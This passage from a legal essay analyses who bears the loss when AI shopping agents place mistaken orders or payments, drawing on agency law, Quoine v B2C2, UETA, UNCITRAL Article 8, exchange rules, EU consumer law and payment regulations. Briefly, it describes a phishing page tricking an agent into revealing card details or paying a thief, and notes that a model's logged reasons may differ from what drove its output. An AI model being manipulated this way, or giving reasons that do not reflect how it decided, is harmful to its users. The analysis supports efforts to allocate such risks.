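The agency rules are hard to apply when the supplier doesn't know that an agent is involved, which is often the case when agents use ordinary store pages, because a supplier that thinks it is dealing with the firm itself has no belief about anyone's authority. A court could solve this by treating the login as the firm's assurance that whoever uses it may place orders. The Restatement already has a rule for the reverse situation, in which the counterparty knows about the agent but not the principal. A hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than the counterparty would reasonably have expected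 if it had known about the principal. That rule would apply to a platform that bought the filters in its own name for the firm. It would be odd if concealing its use of software protected the firm more than concealing its own involvement.

### A limit the supplier can read

The answer changes if the agent presents a mandate (a recorded instruction that the supplier's software can read) limiting it to 400 filters. The supplier can then no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority to buy 4,000, so under the agency view the firm is not liable for that order.

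The supplier should not gain much by arguing that its software ignored the mandate and nobody there saw it. In *Bockhorst*, one division of State Farm knew about the accident while another processed the payment, and the Tenth Circuit attributed that knowledge to the whole company. The court also applied a rule that information which would lead a prudent person to inquire counts as notice of whatever the inquiry would have revealed. A supplier that accepts mandates at its checkout but never reads the quantity field is in a similar position. The case against the supplier is weaker if the mandate went only to the payment provider, because the supplier had nothing to read.

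The instrument view can lead to the same result for a different reason. On this view, the firm has in effect sent two messages through its own equipment, an order for 4,000 and a statement that it will buy no more than 400. A reasonable supplier would not read them together as a clear offer to buy 4,000. The choice between the views therefore matters less when the supplier can easily see the limit.

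### A user who keeps the goods

Suppose the 4,000 filters arrive, and the firm installs 400 and sells another 1,000 to a neighbouring business. Under the agency view, this looks like ratification. The firm knew what had happened and treated the goods as its own, so it owes the full $48,000 even if the agent had no authority. It cannot ratify the purchase of the 1,400 filters it used or sold and reject the other 2,600. Storing the delivery while asking the supplier to collect it would not look like ratification, because it does not suggest assent.

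The firm can wait before ratifying, which lets it speculate somewhat on the price of filters, much as it could under Option C of the European Law Institute's draft. But the supplier can end the wait by withdrawing before the firm ratifies.

Read literally, the doctrine of ratification does not cover software. The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming an act "done by another". It reports a case about a text-message advertisement in which a court refused to find ratification because the sender had not been acting as the defendants' agent. A program is not "another" person, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy. Under the instrument view, there is nothing to ratify because the order has bound the firm since 2 a.m. Keeping and reselling the filters then matters only because the firm may lose a right to reject them or undo the sale.

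### The website owner's permission

A user can authorise an agent to buy from a website, but the website's owner may object. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity released its Comet browser anyway, with an optional Assistant that shops at the user's direction. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted an injunction against Perplexity.

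On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the court order against Perplexity in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Amazon had to show that Perplexity "accessed" its computers without authorisation. The judges concluded that the user had accessed them, using Perplexity's Assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's own servers never connected to Amazon's. They added that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

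This partially supports the instrument view. The judges noted that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents, and they limited their ruling to "access" under the two statutes. They read the federal statute narrowly in part because it is a criminal law, a reason that would not apply to a dispute over the price of filters. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether the answer would change if it exercised more control over the Assistant. A provider whose agent browses from the provider's own servers might therefore fare worse. Perplexity's successful argument could also work against its customers, because if the Assistant's acts are the user's acts, a mistaken purchase is presumably the user's as well.

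Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, with a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates the Conditions of Use that customers have agreed to. The next day, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

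A customer who sends Muse to Amazon may therefore be breaking a contract with the store even though the agent does what the customer wants. But the store's ban should not release the customer from a purchase that the store accepted and shipped, because the customer would be relying on their own breach. Under the agency view, a ban could also help the filter supplier, because a supplier whose terms forbid agents can more reasonably assume that a person at the firm placed the order. The supplier would lose that argument if its software had recognised the agent and taken the order anyway.

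### Publishing an agent's limits

Under the instrument view, the firm gains relatively little by publishing its agent's limits. An order that exceeds them is still the firm's act, though a visible limit may show that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. The firm would do better to build a cap that stops the agent from placing such an order. Suppliers have little reason to build software that reads the limits, except to avoid arguments with customers.

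Under the agency view, a private limit gives the firm almost no protection against an unsuspecting supplier, while a published one may defeat the supplier's claim. Patel recommends making the boundary of the agent's discretion visible in the transaction record. The firm has to choose that boundary carefully, because a supplier who sees a ceiling of $50,000 can rely on an order for $48,000. A published price limit also weakens the firm's bargaining position, since a seller that knows the agent may pay $15 a filter has less reason to offer $12. A limit on quantity, or a rule that a named buyer must confirm any order above 1,000 units, reveals less about what the firm is willing to pay.

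An agent can present its limits only if it identifies itself as an agent, and stores can use that information to block it. The Perplexity case centered on the company's decision not to send a signal that would have told Amazon when the Assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. As long as stores block agents that identify themselves, users who want the protection of a published limit may have to buy from stores that accept such agents.

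## When a mistaken commitment can be undone

A firm bound by its agent's order may still have the right to undo it. The law attributes the order for 4,000 filters to the firm, and the supplier's acceptance turns the order into a contract. To avoid paying, the firm needs a ground for undoing that contract.

Some grounds make a contract void, which means it never existed and neither side can enforce it. Others make it voidable, which means it stands until the party with the right to cancel does so. That party can lose the right by waiting too long or by using the goods. If the original buyer has already resold the goods, an innocent new buyer normally keeps them if the original contract was voidable, but may have to return them if it was void.

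### What the supplier knew

Courts in common-law countries judge an order by what it conveys to the supplier, so a buyer cannot get out of a contract just because it made a mistake. The main exception is unilateral mistake, where one side is mistaken and the other knows it.

The mistake must concern a fundamental term, such as price or quantity, and the other party must actually know of it, as the Singapore Court of Appeal explained in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The contract is then void, because a party who knows that an offer is a mistake cannot claim to have agreed to it. Judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and they treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. If an agent orders filters and the supplier's night manager guesses that the quantity has an extra zero, but rushes to ship them before anyone can call, the supplier should lose.

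Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside under equity, a body of more flexible rules that judges developed alongside the common law. The contract is voidable under these rules if the other party should have known of the mistake, even if it did not, and also behaved unconscionably. English cases, on balance, do not recognise this ground.

American law requires the other side to have known less. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, as Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and hurt the mistaken party. It is then enough that the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. In one of their examples, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. If the agent leaves the French hotel a note mentioning the Texas conference,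 the hotel arguably has reason to know of the mistake.

But an American court will not help a party who bears the risk of the mistake. Stern and Greenwood ask but do not answer whether customers take on that risk simply by using software known to make errors. The supplier's argument would be strongest if the developer had warned the firm about wrong quantities and the firm had still given the agent a $50,000 card with no limit on quantity.

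English and Singapore courts also distinguish a mistake about a term from a mistaken belief about the background to the deal. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. The judges held that he could escape the contract only if the seller knew he believed old oats were part of the bargain, not merely that he thought the oats were old. In a 2008 case, Statoil settled a claim after its employee used the wrong date for the end of a ship's unloading. The other side noticed and said nothing, and the settlement stood.

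The quantity of filters is plainly a term. The flight dates in the holiday that Wagman describes are also terms, but the airline cannot know that they are wrong. The hotel's distance from the beach is usually only background. Even if the hotel realised that the family expected a seafront hotel, the family would probably have to pay unless the hotel had misled their agent.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

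These rules assume that someone on the other side could have noticed the mistake. In *Quoine*, both sides of the trades were software.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that others could trade. Its quoting program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices and stopped posting new offers in the ether-bitcoin market. Over the next six days, the existing offers dwindled.

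B2C2, a trading firm, also used a program to trade on the exchange. The program based its prices on the 20 best offers available, but it needed a price even if the market was empty. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had therefore set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, the market became so thin that the exchange's software wrongly treated two customers as unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Once it had used up the cheaper offers, the best price left was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the going rate, and received 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

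Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine said in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the statement had not become part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake.

Four of the five judges rejected that argument. In their view, there was no mistake about a term, because both programs had traded as designed. The customers' only mistaken assumption was that the exchange would work properly. The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case that conclusion was wrong.

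The majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so the judges could trace its offer back to the person who chose the fallback price. They asked whether Boonen knew or had reason to know, when he wrote the program, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from the mistake. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. A programmer who discovers that a fault is producing absurd bids and leaves the program running to exploit them would fail this test.

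The majority held that Boonen did not have the knowledge needed to undo the trades. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice and thought a sale at that price unlikely. On the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave the email no weight as proof of what he knew because he wrote it after the contracts had formed.

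Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the trades were not void at common law but would have set them aside in equity. His test was what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and Boonen's email showed the answer. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He considered it important that B2C2 had suffered no detriment from the reversal and that no outsider had acquired the bitcoin. He did not treat Quoine's carelessness as decisive, since a mouse gnawing through a cable could have caused the same trades.

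The majority's approach lets traders predict whether a deal will stand. These traders had chosen a system in which nobody would look at a deal before it was made, and they had not negotiated a right to review it afterwards. Lord Mance's test is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high, but much harder when the price is only twice too high. Still, the majority's test rewards people for not thinking ahead. Boonen won partly because he had not considered in any detail how a sale at 10 bitcoin might happen. A more careful programmer who realised that only a malfunction could cause such a sale, and kept the price anyway, would be in a worse position.

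### When nobody chose the price

The majority confined its test to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Suppose the filter supplier also sells through an AI agent, which its manager has told to get the best terms it can. The agent offers the filters at $120 each, and the firm's agent accepts. Nobody typed in the $120 the way Boonen typed in the 10. The engineers who trained the model never thought about filters, and the manager was asleep when the agents made the deal. If a court looks for a programmer who foresaw the mistake, it won't find one, so the supplier keeps the money however absurd the price.

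A court may be able to avoid that result under *Quoine*, because the majority also mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". A manager who had told the agent to accept oversized orders at once and refuse all cancellations would have shown an intention to exploit mistakes. But most managers won't give such an instruction, and most won't know about a particular deal until it is done.

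A court could instead attribute to the supplier whatever information its agent had processed, much as the Tenth Circuit pooled the knowledge of State Farm's divisions. An agent's log might record that an order was ten times the customer's usual size and probably an error, which would be better evidence of knowledge than anything in *Quoine*. But this approach would favour suppliers whose agents don't check for errors or don't keep logs, and the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that produced its output.

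Lord Mance's test suits AI agents better, because the court compares the deal with the market and doesn't have to find a human decision inside the software. But it might not help the firm that ordered 4,000 filters. Twelve dollars was the normal price, and many businesses buy that many filters, so only a supplier that knew the firm's usual orders would see at once that something had gone wrong. The firm's position is worse under the majority's test, because whoever programmed an ordinary online checkout did not intend to exploit buyers who add a zero by mistake.

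### Errors under UETA

The best-known error rule in section 10 of UETA lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. A shopper who types 40 instead of 4 on a store's website, and is never shown a confirmation page, can use this rule. The shopper must promptly tell the store about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The store cannot remove this right in its terms.

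Some commentators think this rule also protects people from their own AI agents, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the text. Stern and Greenwood write that a customer can reverse a transaction if the shopping agent provided no means of preventing or correcting the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the section similarly and advises agent providers to add confirmation prompts, which are a good idea either way.

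West Virginia's current version, *Effect of change or error*, covers only mistakes that individuals make themselves while dealing with an electronic agent "of another person". It does not cover a shopper who asks for 4 filters and whose own agent orders 40, because the shopper made no error and the agent was not the store's. UETA's drafters wrote in their official comment that an error by an electronic agent is a system error, to which this rule does not apply.

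The rule assumes that the "other person" received the mistaken record and supplied the goods in return. Here the store, not Meta, did both. That counts against a shopper who might argue that an agent such as Muse is the electronic agent of "another person" because it belongs to Meta. The argument could fit a case in which the shopper mistypes the instruction to Muse, but it also conflicts with the rule on attribution, which binds the shopper because Muse acted as the shopper's tool.

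The filter firm has a further difficulty, because the right belongs to individuals. It might do better under another part of section 10, which applies when both sides have agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can avoid any error the other would have caught by following it too. For example, the firm and its supplier might agree that the firm's purchasing system will send a separate total for each day's orders, and that the supplier will compare it with the orders it receives. If the system orders 4,000 but sends a total of 400, and the supplier ships 4,000 without comparing the two, the firm can avoid the error.

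Without such an agreement, UETA leaves the matter to the law of mistake. The drafters give an example close to the filter order, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's information system changes the number to 1,000 before the seller receives it. They classed this as a change in the record, but the buyer still has no automatic right to cancel. The buyer can cancel only if the seller ignored an agreed procedure, or knew or had reason to know of the mistake.

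### Unexpected actions under the Model Law

Article 8 of the Model Law, the optional provision on unexpected actions, deals directly with mistakes by software. According to UNCITRAL's guide, some participants in the drafting thought a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law, while others thought it could fill gaps in some countries' laws.

Where Article 8 applies, the supplier cannot rely on the agent's order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. Nobody has to identify a programmer or prove unconscionable conduct. The article covers programming faults, transmission errors and interference by third parties, so it could help a firm whose agent read a fraudster's false minimum order on a web page. It doesn't cover a clerk's typing error, which a separate UN convention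 addresses.

The firm's expectations are judged objectively, as of when the order was placed. Relevant factors include the nature of the contract, the type of transaction, trade practice, the parties' past dealings and what the firm had been told about how the agent works. Article 8 concerns the particular action, and a firm can know that agents sometimes err without having reason to expect an order for ten times the quantity it requested. The supplier's argument that unreliable agents can be expected to botch orders is therefore too broad. The firm's case would be weaker if the agent had already multiplied two earlier orders by ten and the firm had kept using it.

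The supplier's knowledge is harder to prove. A supplier that receives an order for 4,000 filters at the usual price from a new customer has no reason to suspect a mistake, so it can rely on the order. A long history of monthly orders for 400 would help the firm. The firm's case would be stronger still if its agent had presented a mandate limited to 400, or if the supplier had received the same order once a minute all night. The text doesn't settle what a supplier "could reasonably be expected to have known" when its software accepted the order while its staff slept. A court could consider what a person would have noticed in the supplier's records, which would stop the supplier from gaining an advantage by automating its sales desk.

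Article 8 would probably have led to a result closer to Lord Mance's on the facts of *Quoine*. The two customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 could hardly have thought they did. But the article applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 would have relied on the term that made filled orders irreversible. The filter supplier could likewise write "all automated orders are final" into its terms.

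Article 8 also applies to the whole order or not at all. If the supplier cannot rely on the order, there may be no contract even for the 400 filters the firm still wants at $12. If the price has since risen to $15, the firm avoids a $48,000 bill but may have to pay $1,200 more for those 400 filters.

### How stock exchanges cancel trades

Stock exchanges have long had the power to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, regardless of what the parties knew. An older version of Nasdaq's rule let a member that had sent an order by mistake request a review in writing, giving the time, price, number of shares and reasons. An exchange official then decided whether to cancel the trade.

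On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Exchanges cancelled many trades afterwards, and regulators then approved rules that gave officials less discretion. Under those rules, as Nasdaq described them in the Federal Register (2022), a trade in normal hours was generally clearly erroneous if its price differed from the last sale by a set percentage:

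| Last sale price | Difference that made a trade clearly erroneous |
|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| Above $50 | 3% |

In 2022, Nasdaq largely ended these reviews during normal trading hours, because price bands were by then preventing most such trades. Exchanges calculate a band around each share's recent average price and block trades outside it. A share trading at $20 might have a band from $18 to $22. A trade inside the band stands, with a few exceptions, such as when the exchange calculated the band from a wrong price. Nasdaq kept the reviews for trading before 9:30 a.m. and after 4 p.m., when there are no bands. It made the change mainly to give investors certainty, since they had complained that a trade inside the bands could still be cancelled later.

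These rules would have dealt easily with the trades in *Quoine*, but they would do nothing about the filter order, because they test price rather than quantity. If an agent buys 4,000 shares instead of 400 at the market price, the trade stands. Even a catastrophic run of mistakes can stand for the same reason. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, flooded the market with orders, and most of the resulting trades were upheld.

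Exchanges can cancel trades because their members have agreed to the rules in advance. Quoine's main mistake was never making its "aberrant value" clause part of its contracts. UNCITRAL's guide confirms that Article 8 leaves such rules in place. An online marketplace for business supplies could adopt a cancellation rule suited to its risks, such as cancelling any automated order for more than five times a customer's previous largest purchase if the customer objects before dispatch. Both sides' software could apply that rule without anyone having to prove what the other side knew.

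### Fourteen days to change one's mind

Consumers in the EU often don't need to show a mistake to undo a purchase. When they buy online or otherwise at a distance, they can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, says in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that they can do so "for any reason without justification to the seller". For goods, the period normally runs from delivery.

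This solves many problems with shopping agents. If an agent buys the wrong television, the consumer can send it back without producing the instruction or the agent's log, and what the seller knew doesn't matter. Withdrawing has also become easier since 19 June 2026, when EU law began requiring online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their sites, which Baker McKenzie's *2026 Regulatory Watch* calls a "Mandatory Withdrawal Button". The requirement also covers businesses outside the EU that offer goods to EU consumers, according to a summary published by Mondaq.

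The right has large gaps, however. It protects only consumers, so the filter firm cannot use it. It also excludes perishable and made-to-order goods, hotel bookings for particular dates and most passenger transport. The family whose agent booked the wrong weekend could therefore return a suitcase bought for the trip, but not the flights or the room. For purchases the right does not cover, a European buyer must rely on general contract law. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says “I Agree,” Who’s Consenting?* notes that mistake, fraud and duress still apply when an agent accepts an offer.

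Withdrawal also costs money. The consumer often pays for return postage, and the seller must process the return and resell an opened product. Agents could multiply these costs. An agent that can press the withdrawal button as easily as the purchase button might order five televisions, compare them and return four. Sellers would raise prices to recover the expense, or refuse to sell to agents.

The EU has no specific rule on how to share such costs. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that existing law gives little guidance on how to divide the risk between consumer, agent provider and trader when an agent buys the wrong product. CERRE wants the EU to use its planned Digital Fairness Act to clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter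 of 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *What businesses need to know about the EU's New Consumer Agenda*.

### How easy should escape be?

The best argument for making mistaken commitments easier to undo is that enforcing an obvious mistake often wastes money. Suppose the supplier makes $3 on each filter and has not yet packed the order when the firm calls at 9 a.m. Holding the firm to the extra 3,600 filters earns the supplier $10,800, while the firm may lose nearly $43,200 on filters that it cannot use but another customer could have. The supplier did nothing to earn the extra profit except receive an order that neither side would have made deliberately.

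That argument weakens once the supplier has acted on the order overnight. If the firm could cancel freely, it would also have less reason to cap its agent's spending. It could keep good bargains and cancel bad ones, as it could under Option C of the European Law Institute's draft. The EU's right of withdrawal does not cover goods and services whose price depends on fluctuations in financial markets. UETA's drafters likewise thought that a buyer should not be able to use the right that section 10 gives individuals once the goods had changed in value.

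The case for certainty is stronger when third parties may be affected. B2C2's software might have resold the bitcoin within seconds to someone who knew nothing of the malfunction. Lord Mance would have protected that buyer, but a busy exchange could have thousands of such buyers, and unwinding one trade could leave another trader unable to deliver. Exchanges therefore have good reason to block bad trades in advance and let most completed trades stand. That reason is much weaker for a pallet of filters still in the supplier's warehouse.

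A sensible rule for ordinary purchases would therefore allow prompt cancellation before dispatch and make the buyer pay the supplier's actual costs. The law of mistake is poorly suited to this, because a court generally has to enforce the whole contract or none of it, and it decides months later on disputed evidence of what someone knew. The parties can do better by writing a cancellation right into their contract. For example, a clause might let the firm cancel any order above 1,000 units until noon the next day for a 5% fee. Cancelling the whole filter order would then cost $2,400, and the supplier would know to hold the pallet until noon.

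## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment

A buyer who cannot cancel a purchase may not be able to get the money back from a bank or card issuer either. Payments law mainly requires refunds for payments that the account holder did not authorise, and people can authorise a payment without wanting what it buys. The agent in Wagman's holiday example booked flights for the wrong weekend but kept to its $5,000 budget, so a card issuer has no reason to treat the payment as unauthorised.

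A refund from the bank doesn't cancel the contract either. If the filter firm's bank returned the $48,000 but the agent's order still bound the firm, the supplier could demand the $48,000 again.

### Unauthorised transfers from a US bank account

In the US, Regulation E protects consumers who pay by debit card or other electronic transfer from a bank account. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

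A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", which means a card, code or other means of access to the account. The underlying statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, contains the same exception (Justia, *sec. 1693a*). The exception applies even when the person spends more than the consumer allowed. If a mother lends her son a debit card to buy $30 of groceries and he buys a $300 games console, she bears the whole loss. She also bears the loss from any later purchases he makes until she tells the bank that he may no longer use the card.

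A consumer would be much better off if a thief had taken the card than if an AI agent had made the payment. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft bears at most $50, and one who takes longer can bear up to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, liability is unlimited for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

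The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, concedes in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the protections consumers have against unauthorised transfers may not apply when an AI agent makes the payment. Under those protections, a shopper who learns on Monday that a thief has her card number and has spent $300 loses $50 if she reports it on Wednesday. If she waits until the following week and the thief spends another $2,000 on Friday, she can lose $500. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, as the paper explains.

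### "A person other than the consumer"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software cannot be the person who initiates a transfer. When an agent makes a transfer, the initiator must be either the consumer or the company that runs the agent.

Suppose a shopper asks her agent for 4 filters and it orders 40, so she pays $480 instead of $48. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the transfer herself, and the bank owes her no more than if she had typed 40. This reading fits UETA's rule on attribution and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity's Assistant.

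A court could instead find that the company initiated the transfer. The company is a person other than the consumer, and it had no actual authority to buy 40 filters. But the shopper gave it her card details, so she is in the same position as the mother who lent her son the card. She loses the extra $432 on either reading.

Who counts as making the transfers matters more once she notices the mistake. If the company is making them, she can tell the bank that the transfers are no longer authorised, and the bank will bear the loss from any later ones. If she is making them through a tool, the regulation gives her no equivalent right. She would have to disconnect the agent or block the card, and would bear the loss from whatever the agent spent in the meantime.

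The Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether connecting an agent to an account counts as handing over an access device. A shopper who gave the agent only a digital token limited to purchases of up to $48 could argue that it doesn't, at least for the whole account. That is probably her best argument, but it would seldom arise, because a working limit would have blocked the $480 charge.

When a phishing page tricks an agent, the shopper's loss can depend on who initiates the transfer, even if the fraud and the sum are otherwise identical. If the agent reveals the card number and the thief uses it, the thief initiated the transfer, and the official comment treats access obtained by fraud as unauthorised. The shopper should then lose no more than $50 if she reports it promptly. But if the agent pays the thief directly, the shopper's own tool sent the money, and she may get nothing back.

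A consumer has a stronger claim if the bank's own assistant makes the mistake. Regulation E requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer as well as an unauthorised one. If a customer asks the bank's assistant to send $50 and it sends $500, she can argue that the bank carried out her instruction incorrectly, without showing that an outsider used her account.

### Credit cards and disputes over goods

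Regulation Z limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It does not contain Regulation E's exception for use by someone the consumer gave the card to. But the limit applies only if whoever used the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear how that test applies to an AI agent.

If the shopper's agent types her name, address and card number into an ordinary checkout page, the store has no reason to doubt an order for 40 filters. The agent probably has apparent authority, so she would owe the full $480. If the agent also shows the store a mandate for 4 filters, the store can hardly rely on the larger order. The issuer could then hold her liable for at most $50, and perhaps nothing, since the major card networks have voluntarily promised cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments. She would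 have to send the filters back, because a payment counts as unauthorised only if she didn't benefit from it.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They normally have 60 days from the statement to do so. This is little help to the family on holiday, because the airline supplied the flights that the agent ordered. The agent also agreed to tickets without the baggage allowance when it accepted the airline's counteroffer. The family would have a claim only if the airline had broken its own terms, for example by selling them a ticket that included two checked bags and then charging $140 for them at the airport.

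Another rule lets cardholders refuse to pay the issuer when they have a good defence against the seller. That defence could be mistake, as with Stern and Greenwood's customer who ended up with a hotel in the wrong Paris. But the rule covers only the unpaid part of a purchase above $50, and the purchase must generally have taken place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. To use the rule, this customer would have to persuade a court that an online booking with a hotel in France took place close enough to home.

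Debit-card users do not have the same statutory right as credit-card users to raise a dispute about goods with their bank. They depend more on chargebacks, in which a bank reclaims a payment from the seller's bank under card-network rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in November 2026 pointed out this difference. A credit card is therefore the safer choice for someone who lets an agent shop.

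### When a business pays

Regulation E does not protect the filter firm, because it covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The $50 limit for credit cards also covers company cards, although an issuer can agree on different terms with an organisation that has at least ten employee cards. But the limit may not help the firm, because it gave its agent a card with a $50,000 ceiling, so the supplier could reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $48,000.

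If the firm paid by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted, would apply. Article 4A governs transfers in which a business instructs its own bank to pay someone. The bank first has to show that the firm authorised the payment or that agency law binds the firm to it. This is easy on the instrument view of AI agents, because the firm sent the instruction through its own equipment. On the agency view, the firm could reply that its agent had authority to spend only $4,800.

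The firm may bear the loss even if it shows that it never authorised the payment. Most businesses agree with their bank on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the law treats the payment as the firm's. The procedure tests whether the instruction came from the firm's system. The agent holds the right credentials, so its payment passes whether it is for $4,800 or $48,000.

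Article 4A has an exception for a customer who can prove that nobody entrusted with its payments, and nobody who got access through the customer, caused the transfer. The exception protects a firm when an intruder breaks in through the bank's systems. The filter firm could hardly use it because one of its own employees connected the agent to the account.

The firm would be better protected if it instructed the bank in writing to reject, for example, any transfer above $10,000 unless a named manager confirms it. If the bank then paid $48,000 without that confirmation, it couldn't rely on the security procedure and would have to prove that the firm authorised the payment or was bound by it under agency law. If it failed, it would owe the firm $48,000 plus interest. But a bank can use its customer agreement to refuse such instructions, so the firm needs to settle this with the bank before it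 connects the agent.

A separate rule applies when the firm and its bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting payment errors. Suppose the procedure requires the bank to check for duplicate payments, and the agent pays the same $4,800 invoice twice. The firm doesn't have to pay the second $4,800 if it followed the procedure and the bank would have caught the duplicate by following it too. The rule also covers a payment larger than the sender intended. But the bank could argue that the $48,000 transfer contained no payment error, because it correctly paid the bill for the 4,000 filters the agent had mistakenly ordered.

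### Consent under EU payment law

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. A bank's contract with its customers can therefore largely determine whether an AI agent's payment counts as authorised. If the contract treats every payment made with the customer's credentials as consented to, the payment is authorised even when the agent buys the wrong thing.

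If the customer didn't consent to a payment, the provider must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer has to report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card, and all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. A bank might allege gross negligence if a customer pasted a banking password into an agent's chat window. The bank's record that the correct password was entered isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented.

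PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer must supply at least two independent proofs of identity, drawn from something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the authentication must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and the payer must be able to see both. Assuming the same prices in euros, a customer who looked at the screen before the filter payment would see €48,000.

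Requiring a customer to authenticate a payment resembles the review that autonomous agents are supposed to make unnecessary. An agent can pay without this authentication only where an exception applies. Exceptions cover payments up to €30 (within cumulative limits), repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and secure payment systems reserved for businesses, which the filter firm might use. A customer can also authenticate once and allow a seller to collect later payments. If a bank fails to require authentication for an unauthorised payment, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

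Unlike Regulation E, PSD2 gives customers a right to a refund for some payments they did authorise. The right applies when the payee initiates the payment, as when a supplier charges a stored card, and the authorisation did not state the exact amount. The customer then has eight weeks to request a full refund if the payment exceeded what they could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending and the circumstances.

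This rule could help with the filter order. Suppose the firm authorised the supplier to charge for whatever its agent ordered, and its bills had always been about €4,800. A €48,000 charge is far outside that pattern, so the firm could seek a full refund, although it would still have to pay the supplier for any filters it kept. The supplier's bank would reply that the agent approved an exact total at checkout. The firm may also have signed away its right to a refund, which PSD2 allows businesses but not consumers to do. The rule would not help the family on holiday, because their bookings stayed within the €5,000 they expected to spend.

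The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. On 27 November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on both. PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026 because the new regulation will apply only after a long transition period.

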